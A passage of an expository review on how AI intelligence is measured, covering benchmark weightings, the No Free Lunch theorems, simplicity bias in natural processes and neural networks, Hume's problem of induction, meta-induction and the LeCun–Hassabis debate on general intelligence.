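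Coding is probably another reason. GPT-6 Astra leads Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on the overall index from Epoch AI, a research organisation. But Fable leads by 167 to 164 on software engineering alone, Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. Coding makes up a quarter of the Intelligence Index but is only one of GDPx's eleven fields. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first even though it describes the model as bad at software engineering.

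### Do these tests measure intelligence?

One objection is that such tests measure usefulness, or likeness to people, rather than intelligence. Goldfeder and colleagues argue that evolution specialised people for survival in the physical world, and that people overlook their own blind spots. Magnus Carlsen seems brilliant at chess only because other people are much worse, and ordinary computer programs easily beat him. On this view, a human-centred test is not general. Hendrycks and colleagues answer that people are the only existing example of general intelligence, and they present their score as a measure of human-level ability, not of economic value.

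The objection is right that the scores have a limited meaning. A high GDPval score is evidence about office work, but it doesn't show much about how a system would handle problems that no person has faced. Still, an employer choosing a model wants to know about office work, and a more abstract measure would help them less.

Even as measures of usefulness, the scores need checking against actual jobs. Patwardhan and colleagues found that GPT-5 did worse when they shortened the instructions and left it to work out the context, as employees often must. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on Epoch AI's own work. None met Epoch's standard for employees, including the two at the top of Epoch's index.

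Economic weights also go out of date. GDPval selects sectors using figures from the second quarter of 2024. If AI took over much of an occupation's work, the wages paid for it would fall, and a later version of the test might drop the occupation because AI had become good at it. Keeping the original list would make scores comparable over time, but the test would gradually become less representative of the current economy. Hendrycks and colleagues largely avoid this problem because they rely on a theory of human abilities, which changes more slowly than the labour market.

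A more serious worry is that designers can tune the weights to get the ranking they want. On 3 September 2026, GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol tied at 61 on the Intelligence Index. The next day, Artificial Analysis (2026) published a revised index on which Astra led by 4 points. The company had replaced some tasks, corrected some grading, and given more weight to questions and answers it keeps from developers. It was legitimately trying to make the index harder to game, but a designer with worse motives could make changes of the same size.

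Basing a test on an outside source reduces this freedom but doesn't remove it. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that Hendrycks and colleagues cannot rewrite the psychological theory behind their test, but still choose the weights and how to combine scores. Designers can publish these choices before they test any models. Results that go against a designer's interests are also reassuring, as when OpenAI's own test ranked an Anthropic model first.

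### Drawing tasks at random

Designers would have less room for tuning if they drew their tasks at random. Dhar and colleagues propose replacing intelligence with *generality*, which they define as a model's expected performance on tasks from a distribution Q:

$$E_G(M)=\mathbb{E}_{t\sim Q}\,[f_M(t)]$$

Here f is the performance of model M on task t, between 0 and 1. They argue that this requires neither a fixed list of tasks nor a hidden quality called intelligence. If the tasks are drawn independently from Q, the standard error of the estimated average is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of tasks. For example, if a model's scores across tasks have a standard deviation of 0.3, the standard error is 0.15 with four tasks and 0.03 with a hundred.

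This is the familiar weighted sum, with Q as the weighting. Testing more tasks makes the average under Q more precise but gives no evidence that Q is the right distribution. The square-root rule also holds if Q is a uniform weighting under which all learners tie. Dhar and colleagues assume that tasks come from one distribution, and so concede that somebody has to choose it.

Independence is also a strong assumption, because designers usually select tasks deliberately and many tasks resemble each other. If a model always got the same result on all five GDPval tasks from an occupation, the 220 tasks would provide only as much information as 44, and the standard error would be about 2.2 times as large as independence implies.

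Dhar and colleagues accept that a plain average can change arbitrarily depending on which tasks are sampled. They therefore also arrange tasks by difficulty and measure how widely a model's successes spread along that scale. A narrow spread is supposed to mean that the model reliably solves easy tasks and that its success rate then drops sharply as tasks get harder, so they use the reciprocal of the spread as a direct measure of generality.

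Oddly, the formula can give a more capable model a lower generality. A model that solves everything up to difficulty 1 and nothing harder has a generality of about 3.5, while one that solves everything up to difficulty 10 has a generality of only 0.11. The spread also still depends on Q, because a model's success at each level of difficulty is an average over the tasks that Q supplies at that level.

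## Does the real world have the structure these weightings assume?

If the weights are meant to represent how likely each problem is, rather than how much people care about it, a tester needs evidence about the world. The evidence that real problems are not uniformly distributed is overwhelming. There is also good evidence that they are biased towards simple functions in the domains researchers have studied, but it does not single out one particular weighting.

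### Regularities in physics

There are 256 to the power of a million possible greyscale images with a million pixels and 256 shades per pixel. Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick (2016), in *Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?*, point out that an arbitrary rule for recognising cats would need a separate probability for each image, far more numbers than there are atoms in the universe. Yet neural networks can recognise cats using only thousands or millions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. They argue that this is possible partly because physics greatly restricts the data a network is likely to receive.

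Their example is a microphone that measures air pressure at n successive moments. Physicists often describe such a system by the logarithm of each state's probability, which in many physical theories is a polynomial of degree 2 to 4. If the degree is 2 and n is 1,000, the polynomial has 501,501 coefficients, because any two moments may be linked. *Locality* means that things directly affect only their immediate surroundings, so only the links between neighbouring moments remain and the number of coefficients falls to a few thousand. *Symmetry* here means that the same law holds at every moment, which leaves just three coefficients. Roughly, these set the average pressure, how much it varies, and the link between neighbouring moments.

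If neighbouring pressures tend to be alike, a smooth recording is more likely than the same values in a shuffled order. The weighting is then not block uniform, so optimisers no longer all perform equally well on average.

A series of simple steps can also produce complicated data. In another example from Lin and colleagues, about ten numbers describing the universe determine the statistics of its early density variations, which take about 10⁴ numbers to record. These determine the pattern of ancient radiation across the sky (10⁸ numbers), which mixes with radio noise from our galaxy (10⁹) before a satellite records it (10¹²). Scientists can describe the whole process in a handful of papers and software packages, whereas an arbitrary set of a trillion measurements has no such description. A network with many layers can work backwards through such a hierarchy one step at a time.

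Lin and colleagues accept that these arguments need checking case by case. A simple system can produce very complicated data if someone records only some of its variables, or scrambled combinations of them. Batterman and Woodward (2025), in *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions*, doubt that low-degree polynomials are the right functions to focus on. To recognise a dog from pixels, a network has to detect correlations among many pixels at once, and Batterman and Woodward attribute its success to statistical regularities of that kind in real images.

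### Why many processes favour simple outputs

A strand of RNA is a sequence of four kinds of chemical unit that folds into a shape. There are about 10³³ sequences of 55 units but only about 10¹³ shapes, and half of the sequences fold into fewer than 0.1% of the shapes. *Input–output maps are strongly biased towards simple outputs* (Dingle, Camargo and Louis, 2018) explains why the common shapes tend to be simple.

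Their argument treats folding as a map from inputs to outputs. Someone who knows the map could run it on every input and list how often each output appears. Few outputs can be very common, so the common ones can have short codes. For example, an output that comes from one input in 1,024 needs a code of only about 11 bits. Adding a description of the map gives a complete description of the output. If the map is simple, a common output must therefore be simple too, and a complex output must be rare. This leads to the approximate bound

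$$P(x) \lesssim 2^{-a\tilde K(x)-b}$$

Here P(x) is the probability that a random input produces the output x. Kolmogorov complexity is uncomputable, so K̃(x) is an estimate based on how well a standard compression method shortens x. The constants a and b depend on the map. The map must be simple and nonlinear, with many outputs and far more inputs than outputs. It must also not produce many outputs that the compression method can't shorten but short programs can generate, such as the digits of π.

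Dingle and colleagues tested the bound on several systems.

| System | Share of outputs that come from half of the inputs | Slope a |
|---|---|---|
| RNA folding | under 0.1% | 0.32 |
| Model of a cell's daily rhythm | 2% | 0.31 |
| Model of a financial trading strategy | 0.6% | 0.60 |
| Rules for drawing plant shapes | 3% | 0.13 |

For the model of the daily rhythm, researchers chose the 15 parameters at random a million times and recorded whether a chemical's concentration was rising or falling at each of 50 moments. In all four systems, the probability of an output fell steeply as its complexity rose. *Bounding phenotype transition probabilities via conditional complexity* lists later examples of this pattern, including protein structures and dynamical systems.

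The bound is an upper limit, so simple outputs can also be rare. *Generic predictions of output probability based on complexities of inputs and outputs* finds that outputs far below the limit come from unusually simple inputs. There are few such inputs, so these outputs have little total probability.

A process can also be far from uniform without favouring simplicity. Dingle and colleagues built a map from 32 bits to 32 bits using a table of 1,024 random entries, each 1 or −1. More than half of the inputs mapped to fewer than 0.1% of the outputs, but the common outputs were no simpler than the rare ones. The map was complex, and its details determined which outputs were common. It is still unknown how many natural processes are simple enough for the bound to apply. *Exploring Simplicity Bias in 1D Dynamical Systems* predicts that a wide class of maps will show simplicity bias, but adds that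 nobody has yet determined which ones.

### Real datasets and the networks that learn them

*The No Free Lunch Theorem* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) tests directly whether real labels look uniformly random. CIFAR-10, a standard dataset, contains 60,000 small photographs in ten classes, and listing all their labels takes about 199,000 bits. A trained network can shorten this list, because someone who has the photographs and the network needs extra information mainly where the network is wrong or unsure. The full description consists of the compressed network, this extra information and the code for decoding them.

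Goldblum and colleagues found that this description was much shorter than the plain list for CIFAR-10, for the similar CIFAR-100, and for most of the tables of non-image data they tried. If the labels were uniformly random, the chance of saving even 100 bits would be at most one in 2⁹⁹.

They also applied networks designed for photographs to tables of data about airline delays, clicks on adverts and other subjects. Each row became a picture in which every pixel held one entry, so neighbouring pixels had no special connection. The networks still predicted well, and a mathematical guarantee based on how far the trained networks could be compressed accounted for most of their accuracy. This suggests that photographs and tables share some structure, but not that one bias is best for both. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) cites work by Teney and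 colleagues in which a standard type of network had a nearly optimal bias for classifying images but not for learning from tables.

Language models favour simple sequences too. Goldblum and colleagues generated number sequences from short formulas, such as (2 + i) × i, which gives 0, 3, 8, 15 for i from 0 to 3. The probability GPT-3 gave to a sequence fell exponentially with the length of its shortest formula. GPT-3 could have learned this preference from human text, so they also tested an untrained GPT-2 with random parameters. It produced repetitive strings such as 0, 1, 0, 1 far more often than irregular ones. This model had seen no data, so its preference is evidence only about the network's design. The evidence about the world is that networks with this preference succeed on real problems.

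Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, tested whether these networks succeed because of their bias toward simple functions. They used functions that assign 0 or 1 to each of 128 inputs, and trained networks on 64 of them. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit any such training set. They varied the strength of the bias by changing the range of the networks' initial random parameters.

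Both versions fit the training data perfectly, but the one with the stronger preference made far fewer errors on the other 64 inputs when the true function was simple. When the true function was very complex, both did badly. A learner that chose uniformly among the functions that fit did no better than chance. Averaged over all possible true functions, the three learners perform equally well, as the No Free Lunch theorem requires.

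The preference for simple functions has to be strong to outweigh the number of complex ones. Each extra bit of complexity roughly doubles the number of functions, so there are about 2⁶⁰ times as many functions at 100 bits as at 40. If each complex function is 2⁶⁰ times less likely than each simple one, the two groups are equally likely overall. But if each is only 2³⁰ times less likely, the complex group is about a billion times more likely. In the network with the weaker preference, the simplest functions were about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average function, yet the network still mostly produced complex ones.

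Weakening the preference also raised the error on photographs and handwritten digits. When Mingard and colleagues made the digit task more complex by replacing some labels with wrong ones, the advantage of the stronger preference shrank. Changing the initial parameters could have affected training in other ways, but for the small networks, Mingard and colleagues could predict the main results using only the networks' preference before training and how well functions of each complexity fit the data. The experiments are good evidence that these image tasks have the kind of simplicity that neural networks favor.

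Researchers are still working out where the networks' preference comes from. Ebtekar and colleagues point to a proof that in wide networks, a disproportionate share of parameter settings produces functions that much narrower networks could also compute. Narrow networks are similar to short programs, but not equivalent to them. Sterkenburg and colleagues add that a preference for simple functions does not by itself explain success, because it helps only if the true functions are simple in the same sense.

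### Simple functions that no efficient learner can predict

A function can have a short program and still be impossible for any practical learner to learn. One example is a *pseudorandom function*, which is selected from a large family by a short secret key. Anyone with the key can compute the function quickly, but without it no efficient algorithm can distinguish the function from a truly random one, even when given its values at points the algorithm chooses. *Mathematical foundations of modern cryptography* gives the theorem that such functions exist if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, but much of cryptography assumes they do.

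No efficient learner can predict new values of a pseudorandom function better than chance, because doing so would distinguish the function from a random one, which no efficient algorithm can do. *Samplability makes learning easier* (2025) credits this observation to Leslie Valiant. *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025) describes a proof that simple circuits, only five layers deep, can compute such functions if factoring certain large numbers is hard.

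A learner with unlimited computing power would not have this difficulty. Suppose a pseudorandom function has a million possible inputs, and its program, including a 256-bit key, is 2,500 bits long. If the learner sees a random tenth of the values and chooses the simplest function that fits them, Lattimore and Hutter's result limits its error to about 5%, ignoring constants. But finding the key by trial and error could take up to 2²⁵⁶ attempts, or about 10⁷⁷. Pseudorandom functions are therefore hard even to predict, unlike needle-in-a-haystack functions, which are simple but hard to search.

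Giving less weight to slow programs, as Levin's Kt and the speed prior do, would not remove these functions, because they are fast to compute and only finding the key is slow. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) argues that whether data look random or structured depends on how much computing power the observer has. It proposes *epiplexity* as a measure of how much structure an observer with limited computing power can extract from data.

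Their measure also differs from program length in the other direction, because a short program can produce data with a great deal to learn. In Conway's Game of Life, a few rules determine whether each square on a grid is on or off at the next step, and these rules produce patterns that move and interact predictably. An observer with unlimited computing power could simulate every square, but one with less can still make predictions by learning about the patterns, even though they are not part of the rules.

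These points don't undermine the findings about RNA or photographs. But weighting by program length gives pseudorandom functions as much weight as equally short functions that a learner could predict. A tester interested in practical learning would need to treat the two kinds of function differently, but neither program length nor running time distinguishes them.

### Opponents and markets

Patterns can also disappear because somebody exploits them. Suppose two players each choose heads or tails, and the first wins if the choices match. If the first player uses a fixed program to predict the second, an opponent who knows the program can run it and choose the opposite of what it predicts. This opponent is like one of Belot's evil twins, and Ebtekar and colleagues note that it needs only about as much computing time as the predictor. Its program is also only slightly longer than the predictor's,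 so if the predictor is simple, the opponent is too.

Markets can have a similar effect without anyone setting out to defeat a particular predictor. In the trading model that Dingle and colleagues studied, prices tend to return to a historical average, so a trader profits by buying below it and selling above it. If many traders did this in a real market, they would push low prices up and high prices down, leaving less profit for the next trader. Predicting RNA's shape does not change how it folds, so past folding patterns are a safer guide to the future than past price patterns.

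### What people choose to record

Datasets are not a random sample of the world's problems. The classes in CIFAR-10 include aeroplanes, birds and frogs, which people can recognise at a glance. Few people would label 60,000 photographs by whether each shows an odd number of leaves. Sterkenburg and colleagues therefore distinguish the claim that the world is simple from the claim that datasets are simple, because the simplicity of datasets could be partly due to how people collect and classify data.

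Choosing among datasets cannot explain all of the regularity. If labels were uniformly random, a collector would have to search about 2¹⁰⁰⁰ datasets to find one that could be compressed by 1,000 bits. But selection could easily change how common different kinds of regularity appear to be. If researchers publish only the tenth of their tasks that current methods solve, the published tasks will suit those methods much better than the rest.

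Good results on a dataset can also make the underlying task look simpler than it is. *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* warns that simple solutions to hard problems often rely on superficial features of the training data. For example, if every photograph of a boat in a dataset shows water, a network can succeed by recognising water. It will pass a test on other photographs from the same dataset but may fail on a boat in a car park.

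### Does the evidence support one weighting?

Most of this evidence concerns patterns that particular compression methods or neural networks can detect, and these are only some of the patterns a short program can produce. Dingle and colleagues would have obtained much the same results if natural processes favoured easily detected patterns but not short programs in general.

The strength of the preference for simplicity also varies. Under the universal distribution, ten extra bits of complexity reduce a function's weight about a thousandfold. With the slopes Dingle and colleagues found, ten extra bits on their scale lower the bound by a factor of 64 for the trading model, about 9 for RNA and about 2.5 for plant shapes. Some of this variation comes from how they estimate complexity, so the slopes neither refute the universal distribution nor specifically support it.

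Requiring a weighting to favour simple functions does not narrow the choice much, because the functions that any weighting favours have short descriptions in a suitable language. Ebtekar and colleagues prefer to measure description length relative to the information an observer already has. For someone with a copy of *Hamlet*, the title specifies the whole text, while someone without one needs a far longer description. On this view, observers with different information should use different weights.

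The evidence also provides little information about rewards, which an intelligence measure for agents has to include. Hibbard's tie holds even if all environments share the same known physics. We can predict from physics that a cup pushed off a table will fall, but not whether the fall earns a reward. Regular rewards come partly from the goals of people and animals, such as finding food. Food usually satisfies hunger tomorrow as it did today. Evidence about physics, RNA and photographs cannot show how much weight each of these goals should have.

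## Can a weighting be justified without assuming what it is meant to show?

All the evidence that the real world has structure comes from past observations. A tester who uses it to weight future environments assumes that they will resemble past ones. In the eighteenth century, the philosopher David Hume asked what could justify this assumption. Logic can't, because a regularity could stop tomorrow without contradiction. Experience can't either. Arguing that the assumption will keep holding because it has held so far is circular, since the argument relies on the assumption itself.

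Sterkenburg and Grünwald compare the No Free Lunch theorems to the part of Hume's argument that concerns logic. The theorems show that any learner can, without contradiction, do badly on unseen cases. They do not show that an appeal to experience is circular, so a sceptic still needs Hume's argument for that. In *No Free Lunch Theorem, Inductive Skepticism, and the Optimality of Meta-Induction*, the philosopher Gerhard Schurz (2016) goes further, calling the theorem "a radicalized version of Hume's induction skepticism" because it implies that clever methods and blind guessing have the same expected success.

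### Averaging over all weightings

Wolpert treats the uniform weighting as a tool rather than a belief, and he argues that unequal weights do not by themselves show which method to use. He supports this argument by averaging over every possible weighting instead of over every function.

In the example of eight functions on three points, the adaptive optimiser beat the left-to-right one by the weight of 001 minus the weight of 010. For every weighting that favours the adaptive optimiser, swapping these two weights gives another that favours the left-to-right one by the same amount. If all weightings count equally, these leads cancel. More generally, an optimiser's score is the sum of its performance on each function multiplied by that function's weight, so averaging the score over weightings is the same as using each function's average weight. By symmetry, every function has the same average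 weight, so the optimisers tie, as they do under equal weights.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald object that this only moves the uniform weighting up a level, where it needs justification just as much. Schurz (2023) makes the same objection in *Meta-induction as a solution to the no free lunch theorem*, using the example of an event with an unknown probability p. If every p from 0 to 1 is weighted equally, the average probability is one half.

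That example covers only a single event. Over a series of independent events with the same p, counting every p equally gives the same weight to each possible number of successes. As in the urn example, past successes then make another success more likely, so learning is possible. Wolpert's average makes the methods tie again because it includes every weighting of the functions, not just those in which p stays fixed. That result shows that unequal weights alone don't identify the better method, but it gives no reason to trust all methods equally.

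### Cross-validation and its opposite

Wolpert uses the example of *anti-cross-validation*, which chooses the method that does worst, rather than best, on data held back from training. *The Implications of the No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Meta-induction* (Wolpert, 2021) uses two candidate methods: a majority learner, which gives every unseen point the label that was more common in training, and an anti-majority learner, which gives it the less common one.

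Suppose there are six points, and the first four are labelled 1. If one of these labels is held back, the majority learner predicts it correctly from the other three and the anti-majority learner does not. Cross-validation therefore picks the majority learner and predicts 1 for the last two points, while anti-cross-validation picks the anti-majority learner and predicts 0 for both.

| True function | Errors by cross-validation | Errors by anti-cross-validation |
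|---|---|---|
| 111111 | 0 | 2 |
| 111110 | 1 | 1 |
| 111101 | 1 | 1 |
| 111100 | 2 | 0 |

With equal weights, each method makes one error on average. Someone who prefers cross-validation must think 111111 more likely than 111100, but the four observed labels are the same in both.

Wolpert notes that scientists disagree about whether to prefer smooth functions or simple ones, but nobody objects to testing a theory on new data. Yet nobody has written down the weighting that would justify it. He also describes two professors, Smith and Jones, who each choose a search algorithm for every problem they meet. Even if Smith's choices have usually won and Jones has chosen at random, the theorem gives no reason to expect Smith to keep winning.

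### Learning which problems to expect

Perhaps a learner could find the right weighting by keeping a record of the problems it has met. Ebtekar and colleagues prove that this runs into the same theorem. Suppose there are N problems, each a function from n points to k labels, and the learner has seen the complete solutions to the first m. Each problem has kⁿ possible solutions, so the number of ways to fill in the remaining problems is

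$$\left(k^{n}\right)^{N-m}$$

Each possible function comes next in exactly one kⁿ-th of them.

The proof treats the series of problems as a single learning problem. Each possible function is given a number from 0 to kⁿ − 1, and each problem is labelled with the number of the function that solves it. This labelling is itself a function, with N points and kⁿ possible labels. The solved problems are its training set and the next problem is an unseen point, so the earlier counting argument for learning from examples applies directly.

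For example, with two points and the labels 0 and 1, the possible functions are 00, 01, 10 and 11. If the first nine problems all had the solution 00, four lists of ten solutions remain possible, one for each function that could be the tenth. If these lists have equal weight, the probability that the tenth solution is 00 is still only one quarter.

Evolution has shaped learners over billions of years without anyone specifying what they would face, but selection on old tests does not make the survivors better at new ones if all possible behaviours were equally common at the start. Ebtekar and colleagues show this with an infinite population of creatures, each born to compute one function from 19 inputs to 19 outputs. Every day brings one input, and only the creatures whose output equals the input survive. If all functions are equally common at the start, one creature in 6,859 is left after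 the inputs 4, 8 and 11. Only one in 19 of these survivors will pass a test on a new input on the fourth day, the same share as on the first.

The survivors do better than chance if functions that simple circuits can compute were more common to begin with. Ebtekar and colleagues think this was true of early life, because molecules can arrange themselves into simple computing machines. But this is another claim about the world. They make the same point about Goldblum and colleagues, whose argument from the structure of real datasets relies on past success. A learner can change its weighting through experience, often very quickly, but it can't get its initial weighting that way.

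### Failures without a weighting

The corollary, like the original theorem, gives all possibilities equal weight. Belot uses no weighting to compare the successes and failures of the predictors of endless binary sequences described earlier. If success means eventually making no more mistakes, each predictor succeeds on only countably many sequences (they could be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on). After the predictor's last mistake, its guesses determine the rest of the sequence, so each sequence it succeeds on is fixed by a finite beginning, and there are only countably many of those. The predictor fails on all the other sequences, and there are uncountably many of them.

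Belot also considers a looser standard, under which the share of wrong guesses only has to shrink to zero. Each predictor then succeeds on uncountably many sequences, but Belot shows that these are still rare in a topological sense. This can be illustrated with a game in which two players take turns adding as many digits as they like to a sequence. The first wants the predictor to succeed, and the second wants it to fail. If the sequence has 1,000 digits so far, the second player can add another 1,000, each the opposite of the predictor's guess, so that at least half of all its guesses have been wrong. The second player always wins by doing this at every turn.

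The difficulty therefore remains even if we reject the uniform weighting. But "rare" here does not mean improbable. The sequences that computer programs can generate are also countable, yet the universal distribution gives each of them some weight. Belot's results rule out a predictor that succeeds everywhere, but they do not establish how likely any predictor is to succeed in the actual world.

### Following the methods that have done best

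As Sterkenburg explains, the philosopher Hans Reichenbach responded to Hume by hoping to show that induction succeeds whenever any method can, rather than proving that it will succeed. Schurz develops this idea as *meta-induction*, which applies induction to prediction methods rather than to events. A meta-inductive predictor records how well each available method has done and bases its own predictions on those of the successful ones.

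Copying the method that is currently ahead can produce very poor predictions. Suppose one method is right only in even rounds and another only in odd rounds. A predictor that copies the leader, and the first method when they are tied, is wrong every time, although each method is right half the time. Combining the methods' predictions, with more weight on those that have done well, avoids this. With ten methods that start with equal weights, the bound Sterkenburg proved limits the combined predictor's total loss to about 3.3 bits more than the best method's. The bound holds for every sequence, however long, and requires no assumption about which sequences are likely.

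If ordinary induction has predicted better than its rivals so far, meta-induction will now favour it. Schurz regards this as a non-circular answer to Hume, since meta-induction's guarantee holds whether or not the future resembles the past.

Wolpert accepts the guarantee but denies that it solves Hume's problem. Every way of combining predictions is still wrong about the next digit half the time, on average, when all functions are weighted equally. Meta-induction has an advantage only in head-to-head comparisons, because it never falls far behind the best of its methods, while one of those methods can fall far behind it. Standard decision theory compares expected results, so it gives no reason to prefer a method for this kind of advantage. Wolpert adds that scientists consider few theories at once and revise them rarely, so guarantees for predictors that update after every observation have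 little bearing on science.

Schurz replies that the equal average gives no weight to the cases that matter. It treats every digit as a coin toss, so the sequences on which meta-induction outperforms a worse method in the long run have a total weight of zero. But there are uncountably many of these sequences, and they are the ones on which an intelligent predictor has any chance of success. Schurz concedes that in the short run meta-induction incurs small losses in exchange for protection against large ones.

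Wolpert and Schurz also disagree about anti-cross-validation. Wolpert points out that some weightings favour it over cross-validation, so no method can be sure of succeeding whenever another does. Schurz answers that the guarantee covers only *accessible* methods, whose predictions the meta-inductive predictor has access to. If anti-cross-validation is one of them and starts to outperform the others, the predictor will follow it.

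This answer defends the guarantee but also shows its limits. If every accessible method does no better than chance, meta-induction may do no better either, and somebody has to decide which methods to include. The guarantee also applies to prediction, where one can check afterwards whether each method would have been right. An agent, however, sees only the results of the action it took, and the earlier results on regret rule out a comparable guarantee across all computable environments.

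### Justification relative to a model

Sterkenburg and Grünwald reject the demand for one assumption that would justify all learning. Following the philosopher Elliott Sober, they argue that every inductive inference needs some assumption, but that it does not follow that they all need the same one. A doctor predicting the course of a disease and an engineer predicting the life of a bearing rely on different facts, and neither needs a general principle that nature is uniform.

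They apply this to learning algorithms, many of which take a *model* as well as data. A model here is a set of candidate rules or a prior weighting that the user chooses for the problem. Such an algorithm can be justified by showing that it makes good use of whatever model it is given.

Cross-validation is their main example. In a simple version, each of m methods trains on half of n examples, and the one with the fewest errors on the other half wins. If all examples, past and future, are independent draws from the same source, the winner's expected error exceeds that of the best method by at most

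$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln m}{n}}$$

With two methods and 1,000 examples, this is about 2.6 percentage points. By the same reasoning, anti-cross-validation is at most 2.6 points better than the worst method.

Cross-validation and anti-cross-validation can tie on average even though their largest wins differ greatly in size. Anti-cross-validation can never beat cross-validation by more than about 5 percentage points here, while cross-validation wins by almost 100 if every label is the same and the candidates are the majority and anti-majority learners. If the sample is a tiny share of all the inputs, the averages can be equal only if anti-cross-validation wins slightly on a great many functions. Wolpert describes this possibility, in which one method's rare large wins offset the other's frequent small ones. A person who cares about the risk of a large error therefore has a reason to choose cross-validation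 even without knowing which functions are likely.

The guarantee depends on future examples coming from the same source as past ones. In the six-point example, the learner always saw the first four points, so it had no protection against a function that changed at the fifth. Sterkenburg and Grünwald acknowledge this assumption and accept that the choice of model also needs justification. That justification may rest on an earlier inference with its own assumptions, and so on without end, so their account replaces Hume's circle with a regress. This is still progress, because people can examine and test a specific assumption about bearings but can hardly do the same for the claim that nature is uniform.

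### Simplicity relative to what an observer knows

Ebtekar and colleagues try to justify a preference for short programs without claiming that the world is simple. They start from Schurz's idea of accessible methods and, as before, measure a program's length relative to the observer's information, such as a computer's files and its connection to the internet. A method is accessible if a short program can find or build it from this information. The choice of programming language then matters less, because a short command can call any language the observer has.

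Let q be the observer's information, x the data to predict, and p the program of a rival predictor. M^q(x) is the probability that the universal distribution gives to x when programs can consult q, and M^{p,q}(x) is the same when they can consult p as well. Loss is again the logarithm of one over the probability given to the data. Ebtekar and colleagues prove that

$$\text{loss}(M^{q}) - \text{loss}(p) \;\le\; \log_2 \frac{M^{p,q}(x)}{M^{q}(x)} + c$$

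where c depends only on the reference machine. The logarithm on the right measures how much p reveals about the data that q does not.

A program that can consult p needs only a few more bits to run p, so M^{p,q} assigns the data at least a fixed fraction of the probability that p does. The loss of M^{p,q} is therefore at most c bits more than p's. Subtracting the losses gives the bound.

Suppose the data are the results of 100 matches, each as unpredictable as a coin toss. A rival whose program contains the results loses nothing, while an observer without them loses about 100 bits. The rival's lead equals the information it had about the results in advance. If its program contains a million random bits unrelated to the matches, they give it no advantage, and the bound stays small. A bound based on the length of the rival's program would allow a lead of a million bits.

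No short program can create information about the data, so the observer could not have invented a much better predictor. But the observer may still predict badly. In the match example, M^q does no better than chance, and neither does anyone else without the results. The bound also assumes unlimited computing power, and no program can calculate M^q. And because the bound applies to an observer who has to predict, it does not determine how much each environment should count in a tester's score.

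Sterkenburg thinks that giving up computability is too great a sacrifice. He uses the philosopher Hilary Putnam's argument that no computable predictor can learn every computable pattern. Like the opponent who runs a predictor's program and does the opposite, a program can run any computable predictor and always output a digit to which it gives a probability of at most one half. The predictor then loses at least one bit on every digit. Solomonoff induction, which predicts with the universal distribution, avoids this problem only because it is not computable.

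Its supporters treat it as an ideal to approximate. Sterkenburg replies that any computable method counts as an approximation, since one can choose a universal machine that runs only that method within a given time limit. Every such approximation also loses the guarantee that made the ideal attractive. This objection also applies to practical uses of Ebtekar and colleagues' bound, although they present the bound as a theoretical limit, not an algorithm.

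Sterkenburg also doubts that simplicity explains why Solomonoff induction succeeds. Solomonoff induction eventually learns every computable pattern because it gives each one some weight. If a very simple pattern and a very complicated one swapped weights, it would still learn both, though it might take longer to learn the simple one. The guarantee therefore supports giving every computable pattern some weight, but not Legg and Hutter's particular choice of weights.

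### Beliefs and yardsticks

None of these replies produces a weighting of future environments from logic alone. But someone who uses weights to express importance instead of probability makes no claim about the future. Sterkenburg and Grünwald distinguish subjective priors in statistics, which represent somebody's beliefs, from pragmatic ones, which may be chosen because they are convenient or limit the damage in the worst case. We can draw a similar distinction between weightings in intelligence measures.

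A decathlon shows the difference between scoring performance and predicting it. Its points tables determine how much each of the ten events counts, and judges can use them to name the winner without any evidence about the future. An objection that the tables reward sprinters too much is an objection to the purpose or design of the contest. Predicting that the winner would also be the best at an eleventh sport requires evidence about how the sports are related.

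The weights in the Legg–Hutter measure are a chosen standard if their purpose is to reward agents for using Occam's razor. They are a belief if 2⁻ᴷ is meant as the probability of meeting an environment, or if someone infers from a high score that an agent will do well in the actual world. Everitt and colleagues' argument for the universal distribution treats the weights as a belief, because it assumes that a program generated the problem. In Goertzel's formula, the weights on goals can be a matter of choice, but the weights on environments need evidence if they represent how often an agent will meet each environment.

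Tests built around people can also be used either to describe or to predict. Hendrycks and colleagues can compare a system with an educated adult on ten abilities without predicting anything. GDPval's result likewise describes performance on 220 tasks. An employer who buys a model because of that result is predicting that next year's work will resemble those tasks closely enough, and needs evidence for that prediction, such as a trial on the company's own work. Claims that a system will cope with problems nobody has yet faced need the most evidence, since there are no past cases of exactly that kind to check.

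Hume's problem applies to all such predictions, just as it does to predictions about bridges and medicines. It is a reason to state the assumption behind a prediction, but not to treat all predictions as equally good. A tester who only wants a measure can avoid much of the difficulty by drawing test environments at random from a stated distribution, as Legg and Veness did. Tested and untested environments then come from the same source by design.

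## Do the theorems show that general intelligence is impossible?

The No Free Lunch theorems rule out a learner that succeeds at every possible problem, but people who talk about general intelligence rarely mean anything that broad. Several prominent AI researchers have nonetheless cited the theorems to argue that nothing, human or machine, has general intelligence.

Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner, revived the dispute in December 2025 with remarks on a podcast, which The Decoder reported in *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. He said that people use "general intelligence" to mean human-level intelligence, but that human intelligence is highly specialised and only seems general to humans. His example was chess, which humans play badly compared with machines because humans lack the memory to search through many continuations.

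Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence". He accepted that, because of the No Free Lunch theorem, any finite system must specialise to some degree in what it is learning. But he argued that a general system can in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He called brains and large AI models approximate Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of a computer that can run any program. He was impressed that brains that evolved for hunting and gathering could invent chess at all, along with science and airliners.

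Chess is weak evidence for LeCun's claim because it shows how well people do one task, not how many tasks they can do. Someone who can play chess, speak three languages and repair an engine has a wide range of abilities even if a machine beats them at chess.

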